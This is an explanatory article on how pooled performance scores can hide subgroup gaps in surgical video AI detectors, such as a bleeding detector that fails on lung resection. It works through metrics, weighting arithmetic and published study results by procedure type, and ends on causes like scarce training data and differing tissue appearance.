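# Subgroup performance gaps in surgical video AI: how a detector that works on average can fail on one type of surgery

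## Surgical video detectors and what a pooled score measures

A surgical video detector is a computer vision model that reports whether a target, such as an instrument, an organ or a bleed, appears in video of an operation, and usually where. Developers train it on recordings that experts have labelled, then test it by comparing its output with experts' labels on other recordings. They often report a pooled score, a single performance figure computed over all test cases. These cases come from different types of procedure, such as gallbladder removals and bowel or lung resections, and a detector can do well on the common types and badly on a rare one. A subgroup gap is the difference between performance in one such subgroup and performance in the pool or in the best subgroup.

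Few of these systems have reached the market. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices since 2017. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only six from the agency's general and plastic surgery panel and 17 in gastroenterology and urology. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, their consensus study by 92 experts, names inadequate testing as one important reason for the low numbers.

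### Cameras, outputs and uses

Most surgical video comes from minimally invasive surgery. In a laparoscopic operation, the surgeon works inside the abdomen through several small incisions, using long instruments and an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera. The surgeon sees the operation only on a monitor, with a restricted field of view and, as *Gauze Detection and Segmentation in Minimally Invasive Surgery Video* notes, no sense of depth. In robotic surgery, the surgeon steers the instruments from a console and also relies on an endoscopic camera. Both kinds of operation produce video whether or not anyone plans to analyse it, and Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, call this video a native output of the procedure. Minimally invasive technique has spread from the abdomen to chest, urological, gynaecological and skull base surgery.

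Open surgery does not rely on a camera, so to film it someone has to mount one on a lamp, a stand or the surgeon's head, and hands then block the view. Room cameras film the team instead of the wound. The OR Black Box, a commercial recorder, combines sound and video from the room with physiological data. Researchers have also used low-resolution ceiling cameras to estimate how staff stand and move.

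A detector can simply output yes or no for each frame (one still image of the video). Many detectors draw a box around the target, and others trace its outline pixel by pixel, which is called segmentation. The detector in *Synergistic Bleeding Region and Point Detection in Laparoscopic Surgical Videos* (2025) marks both the area that blood covers and the point it comes from, which a surgeon needs to find to stop the bleeding.

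Mascagni and colleagues describe many uses for surgical video AI, both during and after operations. Instrument tracking supports the assessment of surgical skill, because tool movement correlates with expert ratings. Anatomy marking is meant to reduce errors of perception. In one analysis of 252 bile duct injuries during gallbladder removal, the primary cause in 97% of cases was a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook one duct for another. The model GoNoGoNet is designed to help by colouring the zones where dissection is safe or dangerous.

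Bleeding alerts are harder to build. Training examples are scarce because harmful events of any kind occur in about 2% of operations, and blood is often in view when nothing new has gone wrong. *DBT-Bleed* (Mishra, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built to distinguish a new, unintended bleed from residual blood that the surgeon has already dealt with.

Gauze detection is meant to help prevent gauze from being left inside patients. *Repurposing a commercial artificial intelligence vision platform for automated surgical instrument identification* reports that items are left behind in roughly one in several thousand operations. In a large share of confirmed cases, staff had recorded the final count as correct. In *First Investigation of Deep Learning for Intraoperative Gauze Segmentation*, Tomar, Broß and colleagues (2025) trained models to outline gauze in video of robot-assisted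 abdominal surgery. Earlier detectors had done worse on blood-soaked gauze, so the team tested on a generic set of video and a separate bloody set, and reported a result for each instead of a single pooled score.

### The basic measures

Comparing a detector's output with the labels gives four possible outcomes: a target found, a target missed, a false alarm, and background correctly left alone. *Event Detection in Videos* (2026) defines these outcomes for pixels, frames and clips. The usual measures are ratios of the counts of these outcomes. The first three examples below use one invented test with 60 hours of video, 100 bleeds and 120 alerts. Of the alerts, 90 each mark a different real bleed.

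| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also sensitivity or recall) | Share of real targets that the detector finds | 90 of 100 bleeds: 90% |
| Precision | Share of alerts that are right | 90 of 120 alerts: 75% |
| False alarm rate | Wrong alerts per hour of video or per operation | 30 wrong alerts in 60 hours: 0.5 per hour |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together | Two equal boxes, each half covered by the other: 0.33 |
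| Mean average precision (mAP) | Average precision for each kind of target, then the mean over kinds | Grasper 0.90, hook 0.80, clip applier 0.40: 0.70 |

Detection rate and false alarm rate should be reported together. A detector gives each possible target a confidence value, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it raises an alert. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but adds false alarms, so a detection rate quoted alone could come from a detector that alerts almost constantly. *Common statistical concepts in the supervised Machine Learning arena* points out that the number of places where an object detector correctly found nothing is often unavailable. The false alarm rate therefore uses hours or operations as its denominator.

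A common rule counts a detection as correct if the IoU between its box and the true box is at least 0.5. Average precision is calculated for one kind of target, as the area under the curve of precision against detection rate when the confidence threshold moves through its whole range. *Development and optimization of AI algorithms for wrist fracture detection in children* lists two conventions for reporting mAP, either at an IoU of 0.5 or averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The choice matters a good deal because useful detections can fail at the stricter thresholds and lower the score. Reinke and colleagues show this with polyp detections that are good enough for a clinician, who only needs to know roughly where to look. A single mAP also doesn't measure performance at the one confidence threshold a hospital will use, and in the table's example it hides a weak result for clip appliers.

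Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common the target is in the test video. Mishra and colleagues trained their detector on gastric bypass and tested it on clips of gastric bypass and pituitary surgery. A new bleed appeared in 23% of the gastric bypass clips and 67% of the pituitary clips. The detector's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, was higher in pituitary surgery (83%) than in gastric bypass (65%). Yet the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about half or more of the bleed-free pituitary clips, compared with about a fifth of the bleed-free gastric bypass clips. Its alerts in pituitary surgery were mostly right because most of the clips contained a bleed. Reinke and colleagues advise against precision, F1 and plain accuracy when the classes are badly imbalanced, and recommend measures such as the detection rate, which does not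 depend on class balance in this way.

### Counting by frame, by event and by operation

Suppose an operation contains two bleeds, one lasting 120 seconds and one lasting 10, and the detector examines one frame per second. It flags every frame of the long bleed and none of the short one. It has then detected 120 of the 130 bleeding frames, or 92%, but only one of the two bleeds, or 50%. Scoring by operation would count this one as a success if finding any bleed is enough, and as a failure if the detector has to find them all. All of these scores are correct, but the 92% would mislead a surgeon who wanted to know how many bleeds the system misses.

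Frame counts are popular because they are easy to compute, but they work less well for alerts. A detector whose output flickers on and off can label most frames correctly and still raise dozens of separate alarms. In *From Frames to Events* (2026), a study of unusual human behaviour in general video, every leading model scored above 61% on a frame-level measure where guessing scores 50%, but fewer than 10% of the events they reported matched a real one, even under a lenient rule for overlap in time.

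False alarm rates also depend on the unit counted. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports a median of about 31,931 false alarms per hour for surveillance models set to catch 90% of abnormal frames. An hour of video at ten frames per second has only 36,000 frames, so the figure counts frames, and a false alarm lasting one minute would be counted 600 times. The models were still flagging most of the normal video, but the figure isn't comparable to a rate that counts separate alerts.

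Counting by event requires rules about where an event starts, how long it must last and which alert belongs to it. *SurgStreamer* (Xiang and Heiselman, 2026), which describes a system that monitors surgical video for events the team requests, states its rules explicitly. An instrument's appearance counts only after the instrument has stayed in view for two seconds, and absences of up to two seconds do not split it in two. Each occurrence can match one alert, within a set time tolerance. Any repeat alert is a false alarm, and the paper reports false alarms per monitored hour.

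Bleeding is hard to label frame by frame because old blood and new blood can look the same in a single frame. Mishra and colleagues therefore score clips of 300 frames, or five minutes at one frame per second, on whether each contains at least one new bleed. This is coarser than what a surgeon would want from a live alarm, and a clip with three bleeds counts the same as a clip with one.

Averaging by operation gives each patient equal weight, whereas averaging over frames gives more weight to long operations. The choice can change which system ranks first. Reinke and colleagues ranked ten algorithms from a 2019 competition in outlining instruments, using the same 2,231 frames from ten bowel resections each time. They averaged the results first by frame, then by video, by surgical phase (a stage of the operation) and by combinations of these. The original winner lost first place in 80% of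 the alternative rankings. Of 46 surgical AI papers from a leading 2023 conference, 66% described their averaging method unclearly or not at all.

### The pooled rate as a weighted average

Take an invented bleeding detector and count by event. Its test set holds 1,000 bleeds from three procedure types.

| Procedure type | Bleeds | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 800 | 760 | 95% |
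| Colorectal resection | 150 | 138 | 92% |
| Lung resection | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All together | 1,000 | 918 | 91.8% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 91.8%. In lung resection the same detector misses 30 bleeds out of 50.

The arithmetic behind this is short. The pooled rate is all the bleeds found divided by all the bleeds that occurred. Splitting both counts by procedure type gives

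**pooled rate = (w₁ × r₁) + (w₂ × r₂) + (w₃ × r₃)**

where r is the detection rate in a subgroup and w is that subgroup's share of all events. Here it is 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 92% + 0.05 × 40%, or 76.0 + 13.8 + 2.0 = 91.8%. The same formula holds for any number of subgroups, provided that they do not overlap and together cover every event.

A subgroup's share of the bleeds also limits how much it can change the pooled rate. Lung resection supplies 5% of the bleeds, so the pooled rate can range only from 89.8%, if the detector finds none of the lung bleeds, to 94.8%, if it finds them all. If the detector had performed as well in lung resection as in colorectal resection, the pooled rate would have been 94.4%. The 52-point gap between the two procedures therefore lowers the pooled rate by only 2.6 points, which a reader could easily attribute to chance or a harder batch of video.

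The weights are shares of events, which may differ from shares of operations. A procedure type with many bleeds per operation therefore counts for more than its share of patients. Pooled precision weights each subgroup by its share of alerts, and a pooled false alarm rate per hour weights each by its share of video hours. Average precision is not a simple weighted average of subgroup scores, because it ranks the detections from all subgroups in one list.

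Two other summaries treat the subgroups differently. The unweighted mean of the three detection rates, which counts lung resection as much as gallbladder removal, is 75.7%. Xiang and Heiselman average across kinds of event in a similar way, pooling results within each family and then taking the unweighted mean across families. The lowest subgroup rate, 40%, matters most for safety because it shows how badly the detector can perform. Both figures depend heavily on the smallest subgroup, where chance has the largest effect, which confidence intervals can show. Both also change if the evaluator draws the subgroups differently. The unweighted mean describes a real hospital only if the three procedure types supply equal numbers of bleeds there. It is best to print all three figures beside the subgroup table, or the table alone if there is space for only one item.

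A buyer may choose a different detector depending on whether they compare pooled rates or rates for each procedure type. Suppose a second detector finds 90% of bleeds in every procedure type. Its pooled rate is also 90%, which is lower than the first detector's, but it finds 45 of the 50 lung bleeds, while the first finds 20.

Real test results show the same masking. Reinke and colleagues scored seven algorithms that outline individual instruments, using Dice, an overlap measure from 0 to 1 that is closely related to IoU. The overall scores suggested stable performance, but the median score fell by 0.34 in the 260 of 2,231 frames where instruments crossed. Crossed instruments are a visual condition, not a procedure type, but averaging can hide a gap between procedures in the same way.

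The pooled rate also depends on the mix of bleeds, so it can change even when the detector doesn't. Below, the three subgroup rates stay at 95%, 92% and 40%, and only the mix differs.

| Where the bleeds occur | Gallbladder | Colorectal | Lung | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test set | 80% | 15% | 5% | 91.8% |
| Hospital with no lung surgery | 80% | 20% | 0% | 94.4% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 75.7% |
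| Hospital doing mainly lung surgery | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50.7% |

At the hospital doing mainly lung surgery, the detector would miss 493 of every 1,000 bleeds, compared with the 82 implied by the advertised rate. A pooled rate can also understate how well a detector works in ordinary practice. If a developer deliberately adds rare operations to a test set, the pooled rate of a detector like this one will fall even though the detector is no worse. Reinke and colleagues therefore advise reporting subgroup results separately when a test set is enriched in this way, and not treating the aggregate as representative of ordinary practice unless the analysis accounts for how common each kind of case is.

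A hospital that knows the three subgroup rates can put its own mix into the formula to estimate what to expect, assuming each rate is the same in its operating rooms as in the test hospitals. It cannot do this with only the 91.8%.

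## How large the measured gaps between procedure types are

The bleeding example used invented numbers, but researchers have measured gaps of similar size. One instrument detector's score fell by half when researchers moved it from bowel surgery to gallbladder removal. By contrast, a classifier that detects when the camera has left the patient's body ranked frames almost perfectly on video from hospitals that were not in its training data. The size of the gap depends on the task, the measure and the training data.

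The figures below come from seven studies dated 2022 to 2026. Only one trains a single model on several procedure types and reports a score for each type. The seven are a selection, so other studies may do this too. Two of the seven test a model on procedures excluded from its training data, which is harder than testing it on procedures that were rare in that data.

### An instrument detector on unfamiliar operations

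Kitaguchi, Fujino and colleagues (2022) ran an early controlled test in *Limited generalizability of single deep neural network for surgical instrument segmentation*. They trained a network to outline and name ultrasonic shears, an electrocautery device and one model of grasping forceps. All 4,074 training images came from 85 laparoscopic colorectal resections, filmed with one manufacturer's camera system. They then tested the network on four sets of new videos. The first set matched the training conditions, and each of the others changed one of those conditions.

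| Test condition | Videos | Images | mAP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 10 | 369 | 0.941 | 0.887 |
| Other camera systems | 5 | 103 | 0.866 | 0.671 |
| Other forceps | 3 | 124 | 0.772 | 0.676 |
| Other procedure types, average | 16 | 223 | 0.588 | 0.395 |
| Gastrectomy (removal of part of the stomach) | 5 | 65 | 0.782 | 0.565 |
| Liver resection | 6 | 77 | 0.513 | 0.319 |
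| Gallbladder removal | 5 | 81 | 0.468 | 0.300 |

Changing the procedure lowered mAP by 0.353 on average, nearly five times as much as changing the camera (0.075). Scores varied widely among the new procedures. With the same instruments and camera as in training, the network kept most of its score in gastrectomy but lost half of it in gallbladder removal. Forceps with new tip shapes scored 0.123 lower than the familiar forceps alone, which scored 0.895.

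Kitaguchi and colleagues counted an outline as correct only if its IoU exceeded 0.75, a strict rule that could count roughly right detections as misses. That strictness cannot explain the whole drop, because a gap would remain at the common cut-off of 0.5. At least 77% of outlines must have reached that cut-off under the training conditions, where the mean IoU was 0.887, but at most 60% can have reached it in gallbladder removal, where the mean was 0.300.

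A pooled test could easily have hidden this gap. If 95% of the test images had come from colorectal surgery and 5% from gallbladder removal, the mean IoU would have been about 0.86, close to 0.887.

The figures for each new procedure are imprecise because they come from only five or six videos. The paper's standard deviations, such as 0.071 for the mAP in gallbladder removal, measure variation across five trainings of the network from different random starting points, not variation between patients. The team also chose images that showed the instrument clearly and left out blurred or misty ones. Every image contained an instrument, so the scores don't reflect false alarms on empty views. Image flips were the only data augmentation (artificial variation added to the training images), and Kitaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that other augmentation or another architecture might have generalised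 better.

A more important limit for anyone judging a product is that this network's training set contained no gallbladder removals, whereas a detector trained on mixed video may have had some examples of a rare procedure. The drop from 0.941 to 0.468 shows what can happen when a hospital uses a detector on an operation missing from its training video. It probably overstates the gap for an operation that supplied 5% of the training video, but the study's data can't show by how much.

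### Gaps within a mixed training set

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment*, come closest to that second situation. They pooled 11,915 short clips from six procedure types and trained one model to recognise ten basic actions, such as clipping a vessel, pulling a suture or putting tissue into a retrieval bag. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

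The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, also written ROC AUC). For one action, it is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clip showing that action higher than a randomly chosen clip without it. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Procedure type | Clips | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastrectomy | 4,450 | 97.8% | 97.0 to 98.4 |
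| Gallbladder removal | 3,402 | 97.7% | 96.7 to 98.5 |
| Prostatectomy | 2,417 | 95.9% | 94.9 to 96.8 |
| Bowel resection | 576 | 94.1% | 92.0 to 95.9 |
| Nephrectomy (kidney removal) | 467 | 88.3% | 85.0 to 90.9 |
| Hysterectomy | 603 | 85.7% | 82.7 to 88.5 |

AUROC compresses differences near the top of its scale, so a gap of 12 points can look modest beside the one that Kitaguchi and colleagues found. The model ranks a pair of clips wrongly about 2% of the time in gastrectomy and 14% in hysterectomy. The confidence intervals of the two procedures are far apart.

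The published average, 93.2%, gives each procedure equal weight. Weighting by the number of clips would raise it to about 96%, because the three weakest procedures account for only 14% of the clips. The breakdown by action hides the gaps between procedures even more, because all ten actions scored above 90% even though two of the six procedures scored below that level.

The three procedures with the most clips have the three highest scores. The number of clips cannot fully explain the gaps, though, because hysterectomy has more clips than nephrectomy or bowel resection but the lowest score. Xu and colleagues suggest that hysterectomy varies more in anatomy and surgical approach. Some of the figures also rest on very few examples. Only seven hysterectomy clips show tissue going into a bag, and only five bowel resection clips show a surgeon grasping a needle.

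In a later experiment, the same model correctly predicted the surgeon's next action in 90.8% of gallbladder clips and 62.1% of kidney clips. This gap is much larger, but it has several possible causes. The kidney videos came from a hospital outside the training data and showed only suturing, so the hospital and the mix of actions differed as well as the procedure.

These clips are also easier than live video. Each lasts 2 to 40 seconds and contains exactly one action, shown in the centre of the view. A detector in an operating room would have to handle idle periods and overlapping actions, and the cross-validation results do not show whether the gap between procedures would then grow or shrink.

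Studies that train a model on many procedure types do not always report results for each one. *ATLAS* (de Jong, Jaspers and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 121,018 labelled frames from 100 videos of 14 procedure types, along with a model that outlines anatomy and instruments. The model's average Dice score on the test videos is 0.70, compared with 0.85 between two human annotators. The paper breaks the results down by structure but not by procedure. Scores range from 0.94 for instruments and 0.91 for lung to 0.33 for bile ducts, 0.17 for major nerves and 0.03 for the hepatic ligament.

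Scores by structure cannot replace scores by procedure type. Lung appears in only two of the 20 test videos and the uterus in one, while the gallbladder is visible in half. The lung and uterus scores therefore mix the difficulty of the organ with the peculiarities of one or two operations. The test videos also cover just nine of the 14 procedure types, so performance on the other five was not measured, even though the model trained on them.

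De Jong and colleagues tested the model on a separate gallbladder dataset without training it on any of that dataset's labels. It reached a Dice score of 0.83, the same as a comparison model trained on that dataset. The model transferred well to new data, but gallbladder removal is the procedure with the most data in its training collection. The researchers expect weaker results on procedures with less data.

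### Open surgery and minimally invasive surgery

Video of open surgery shows hands, room lighting and a wide field, so it can look very different from endoscopic video of the same operation. In *SurgAtlas*, Bellos, Hardin and colleagues (2026) measured how this difference affects a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images or video. They collected 15,291 surgical videos from YouTube, including 6,182 of open surgery, and trained the same base model separately on the minimally invasive videos, the open videos, and both together.

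The main test consists of 1,428 questions about minimally invasive videos and 1,462 about open ones. A language model wrote the questions and answers, two surgical residents approved each pair, and another language model graded the trained models' responses. Bellos and colleagues also tested whether the models could name the phase of open operations filmed by cameras on surgeons' heads.

| Surgical training video | Minimally invasive questions | Open-surgery questions | Phases in head-camera video |
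|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.0% | 19.9% | 43.8% |
| Minimally invasive only | 40.1% | 29.1% | 24.8% |
| Open only | 32.2% | 38.9% | 62.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 39.0% | 56.1% |

A model trained without one kind of video, either open or minimally invasive surgery, scores about 10 points lower on that kind than a model trained on both. Even the best scores are around 40%, so this is a loss of about a quarter of the combined model's correct answers. The gap from a model trained only on the kind being tested is 9.8 points for open surgery and 7.9 for minimally invasive surgery.

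Training on minimally invasive video raised the score on open-surgery questions from 19.9% to 29.1%, about half the gain from training on open-surgery video. On the head-camera test, however, the model trained on minimally invasive video scored 19 points lower than the base model, which had received no surgical training from Bellos and colleagues. Training on one type of surgery can therefore make a model worse at another, at least when the camera position also changes.

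The study compares laparoscopic and open surgery, each covering many procedure types, and scores answers to questions. A 10-point fall in its scores does not mean that a detection rate would fall by 10 points, but it suggests that a hospital should not assume that results from laparoscopic video apply to the open version of the same operation.

### General-purpose models across procedures

Developers now also apply large general-purpose models to surgical video without training them on the task, which is called zero-shot use. These models have no surgical training set in the usual sense, so their scores reflect how hard each test is for them more than which procedure a developer neglected.

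Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, combined 11 public datasets from seven procedure types into a benchmark called SurgKnowBench and ran 17 models on it. Five of the datasets test whether a model can list the instruments visible in a frame. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, had the highest average macro-F1 on this task. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each kind of instrument, so rare instruments count as much as common ones.

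| Procedure type | Qwen3-VL-32B | Random guessing | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysterectomy | 48.1% | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| Robotic prostatectomy | 37.9% | 16.9% | 24.2% |
| Gallbladder removal | 28.9% | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| Cataract surgery | 10.2% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Pituitary surgery | 5.4% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

The average of 26.1% describes none of these procedures well. But the raw scores exaggerate some of the differences, because the model chooses from a different list of instruments in each dataset, and some lists are harder. Random guessing scores 23.3% in hysterectomy and only 4.3% in cataract surgery. Relative to guessing, the model does about as well in cataract surgery (2.4 times the random score) as in the first three procedures (2.1 to 2.2 times). Pituitary surgery is the exception, at 1.3 times the random score, and none of the 17 models scored above 5.5%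 there.

The same problem affects any comparison between procedures that uses test sets from different sources. An evaluator needs to know whether the detection task was the same in both procedures before calling a difference a subgroup gap. Kitaguchi and colleagues avoided the problem by testing detection of the same three instruments each time.

The 17 models had too little skill at recognising the phase of an operation to allow a useful comparison. The best, a specialised medical model, averaged 24.8% accuracy across datasets, while always naming each dataset's most common phase would have averaged 29.9%.

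Rau, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence*, found a sharper contrast between two procedures. In gallbladder removal, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.72 for the phase when the surgeon dissects around the gallbladder's duct and artery, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.73 for the phase when the surgeon bags the gallbladder. In gastric bypass, both models scored below 0.03 on several phases, including the generic-sounding preparation phase and the more specific test of the new bowel connection. SurgVLP, a smaller model whose training included gastric bypass videos, scored above zero on every bypass phase.

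These are selected phases, so they show the extremes rather than the average difference between the two operations. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rau and colleagues think the models used general knowledge in the easier cases, since a plastic bag is a strong clue to a phase called "gallbladder packaging". A model that succeeds this way can do well on one operation without learning much that helps on another.

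The same evaluation also tested specialised models outside their training data. On a gallbladder dataset, a specialised model trained on its labels had an F1 score of 0.62 for recognising instruments, against 0.34 for GPT-4o. A specialised model trained on a different dataset scored below GPT-4o, and general-purpose models given five labelled examples beat it by up to 58%. Rau and colleagues describe this kind of shift mainly as a change of hospital, so the drop suggests that published scores in general may not hold on other datasets, but it does not measure a gap between procedures.

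### Which tasks carry over

The clearest success comes from the simple task of finding frames filmed outside the patient's body. Surgical recordings often include views of the operating room, because the camera keeps running when someone takes it out to clean it, and these out-of-body frames can reveal who the patients or staff are. Lavanchy, Vardazaryan and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving privacy in surgical video analysis using a deep learning classifier*, trained a model to detect them using 48 videos of 12 types of laparoscopic and robotic surgery. For each type, they used two videos for training, one for tuning and one for testing.

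The AUROC was 99.97% on the team's own test videos. On separate collections, it averaged 99.94% for gastric bypass and 99.71% for gallbladder removal. The detector was trained on just 24 videos, so these results are strong evidence that some tasks need very little data from each procedure. The inside of an abdomen differs from an operating room in much the same way whatever the operation.

At the team's fixed threshold, the detection rate fell from 99.3% on their own test videos to 94.0% for gastric bypass and 94.4% for gallbladder removal. The share of out-of-body frames that the model missed therefore rose about eightfold, from 0.7% to around 6%, while the AUROC barely changed. At one hospital, the detection rate was 89.3% even though the AUROC was 99.1%. Like mAP, AUROC does not measure performance at the one threshold in use, so it can stay high when that threshold no longer suits the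 new video.

Gastric bypass and gallbladder removal were both among the 12 training types, so the outside collections mainly tested transfer to new hospitals, not to new procedures. The test of new hospitals was partial, because one of the two hospitals in the gastric bypass collection had also supplied the training videos. Lavanchy and colleagues do not report separate results for the other ten procedure types.

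Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence by task on procedures absent from a model's training data. They tested their action model on 331 clips from 16 lung lobectomies (removals of one lobe of a lung) in Shenzhen and 210 clips from six liver resections in Singapore. The average AUROC was 88.2% for lung and 90.8% for liver. Both are below the 93.2% average for the six training procedures, though not drastically, and both are above the score for hysterectomy, which was one of those six. Including a procedure in the training set evidently doesn't guarantee good performance on it, although the comparison is rough because the clips came from different sources.

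The averages again conceal larger differences:

| Action | Lung lobectomy | Liver resection |
|---|---|---|
| Putting tissue into a bag | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| Clipping | 89.6% | 97.1% |
| Dissection | 88.3% | 94.7% |
| Needle grasping | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| Coagulation (sealing tissue with heat) | 79.1% | 95.1% |
| Tissue retraction | 80.6% | 80.0% |

The model recognizes putting tissue into a bag well in both lung and liver surgery, even though the bags in the lung videos were less transparent than those in training. It recognizes retraction poorly in both, and sometimes confused it with dissection even in familiar procedures. It recognizes needle grasping well in lung surgery but poorly in liver surgery, and the reverse is true of coagulation, so an evaluator who had tested only one of the two operations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

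In liver surgery the model found 57.5% of needle grasps and 60.0% of retractions. These figures are uncertain because they come from only six patients, and the confidence interval for needle grasping runs from 43% to 72%. They may also be optimistic, because Xu and colleagues set each threshold at the point on the ROC curve with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, while a hospital has to fix its threshold before it has labelled results from the new procedure.

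The results for instruments are mixed. The model from de Jong and colleagues outlines instruments with a Dice score of 0.94 across nine procedure types, while the network from Kitaguchi and colleagues failed on familiar instruments when the tissue around them was unfamiliar. The de Jong model was trained on 14 procedures and puts all instruments into a single class, whereas the Kitaguchi network was trained on one procedure and had to tell three instruments apart. Either difference could explain much of the contrast. The 0.94 is also pooled across procedure types, so the score for any one of them could be low.

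Phase recognition should transfer least between procedure types, because the phases change with the operation. A model trained on gallbladder removal, for example, has no label for testing a bowel connection. Anatomy detectors also lack labels for organs that weren't in their training data, but they can transfer to some extent because many structures, such as arteries and the liver, appear in several operations.

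Surgeons would most want these numbers for bleeding, but none of the seven studies reports a bleeding detection rate by procedure type. The closest evidence comes from Mishra and colleagues, who compared gastric bypass with pituitary surgery and found that false alarms were much more common in the unfamiliar operation. None of the seven studies reports false alarms per hour for each procedure either, so a hospital cannot yet use them to estimate how often a detector would interrupt an unfamiliar operation.

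## Why detection falls on one type of surgery

The invented bleeding detector found 95% of bleeds in gallbladder removal and 40% in lung resection. The right remedy depends on the cause of this gap, which can't be determined from the two rates alone. For example, more lung video may do little if the detector's alert threshold is too high for lung surgery. Nine possible causes are worth checking, and several can contribute to the same gap. Some checks need only the stored test results, while others require relabelling video or retraining the model.

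### Few training cases

Surgical AI research has concentrated on a few operations. *Use of artificial intelligence in the analysis of digital videos* (King, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 122 studies published between 2012 and 2023.

| Feature of the study | Studies | Share of 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal procedures | 75 | 61.5% |
| Gallbladder removal alone | 47 | 38.5% |
| Used a single data set | 97 | 79.5% |
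| Included open surgery | 4 | 3.3% |

The median data set held 70 videos. Cholec80, a widely used public data set, contains 80 gallbladder removals by 13 surgeons. These figures describe studies, so they don't show the mix of surgeries any particular product was trained on, and newer collections are broader. But frame counts in the ATLAS data set still vary widely across its 14 procedure types, because de Jong and colleagues depended on what their source of public video contained. They relabelled the oesophagus as background because it had fewer than 500 training frames, so a model trained on those labels learns to ignore it.

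The effect of scarcity follows from how most detectors learn. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction departs from the label. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, give the standard formula, which for n training frames amounts to

**average loss = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) / n**

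Grouping the frames by procedure type turns this into a weighted average, like the pooled detection rate:

**average loss = (w₁ × L₁) + (w₂ × L₂) + …**

where w is a procedure's share of the frames and L is its own average loss. Suppose gallbladder removal supplies 98% of the frames with a loss of 0.20, and lung resection supplies 2% with a loss of 1.00. The overall average is 0.216. Halving the lung loss would lower that average by 0.010, and so would trimming the gallbladder loss by about 5%, from 0.20 to 0.19.

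Each training step moves the model in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, and each procedure influences that direction with the same weight w that it has in the average. A procedure with 2% of the frames therefore has about 2% of the influence, if a typical frame has equal influence in every procedure. Frames that the model gets badly wrong often have more. In the example, lung resection supplies 2% of the frames but 9% of the total loss. Adhikarla and colleagues point out that this training method assumes training and test data come from the same distribution. The method does not protect a procedure that is rare in training but common at the hospital that buys the detector.

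The detector can fail on lung surgery because the training data has too few lung patients, as well as because lung frames get too little weight. A large network can fit all its training frames, including the rare ones, and still fail on new lung patients, because it learns little about other patients' chests from thousands of nearly identical frames from two or three operations. An evaluator with access to the training data can distinguish the two causes by running the detector on the lung video it was trained on. A low detection rate there suggests too little weight, while a high rate that drops sharply on new patients suggests too few patients.

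The developer can test whether a scarcity of lung videos could account for the whole gap by cutting the gallbladder videos down to the same number and retraining. If the gallbladder detection rate drops to around 40%, scarcity is enough to explain the gap. If it stays far higher, something else about lung surgery is making detection fail. The hysterectomy result from Xu and colleagues is a reason not to assume that scarcity is the cause.

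### Different tissue, lighting, smoke and blood

A detector learns to separate its target from the backgrounds in its training video. The visual cues that distinguish a steel shaft from yellow abdominal fat may distinguish it poorly from dark liver or pale, moving lung. This is a likely reason the network Kitaguchi and colleagues tested did so badly on familiar instruments in unfamiliar operations.

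The same problem can arise within one organ. *Attachment Anchors* (2026) describes a model that predicts where a surgeon should grasp tissue in colorectal surgery. When tested on types of bowel operation absent from its training data, an image-only version performed worst on right hemicolectomy, the removal of the right side of the colon. The paper attributes this to marked differences in appearance and anatomy. Adding a description of the local tissue structure helped most in that operation, which supports this explanation.

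Smoke, blood and poor light also vary between procedures. Reinke and colleagues found clear declines in scores for frames with smoke or motion blur, though these were smaller than the decline for crossed instruments in the same test. A detector can therefore score lower on an operation that produces more smoke, even if it handles the anatomy well.

To test whether visual conditions explain the gap, an evaluator can tag the test frames for smoke, blood, blur and lighting, then compare procedures within each tag. If the detector does equally well on clear lung frames and clear gallbladder frames, the visual conditions explain the gap. If the gap persists in clear frames, the tissue may be the cause. To test that, the evaluator can cut instruments out of gallbladder frames and paste them onto lung backgrounds. Pasting leaves artificial edges, so the evaluator should also paste the same instruments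 onto other gallbladder backgrounds as a control.

### Different instruments

Some instruments appear in only a few kinds of operation, and instruments with the same name come in different shapes. The camera can also change how an instrument looks. Surgeons reach the pituitary gland through the nose, using a thinner endoscope whose lens distorts the image. *PitVis-2023 Challenge* (2024) explains that the distortion makes the centre of the picture look smaller. The instrument's shaft then fills much of the frame, while the tip, which usually identifies the instrument, takes up very little.

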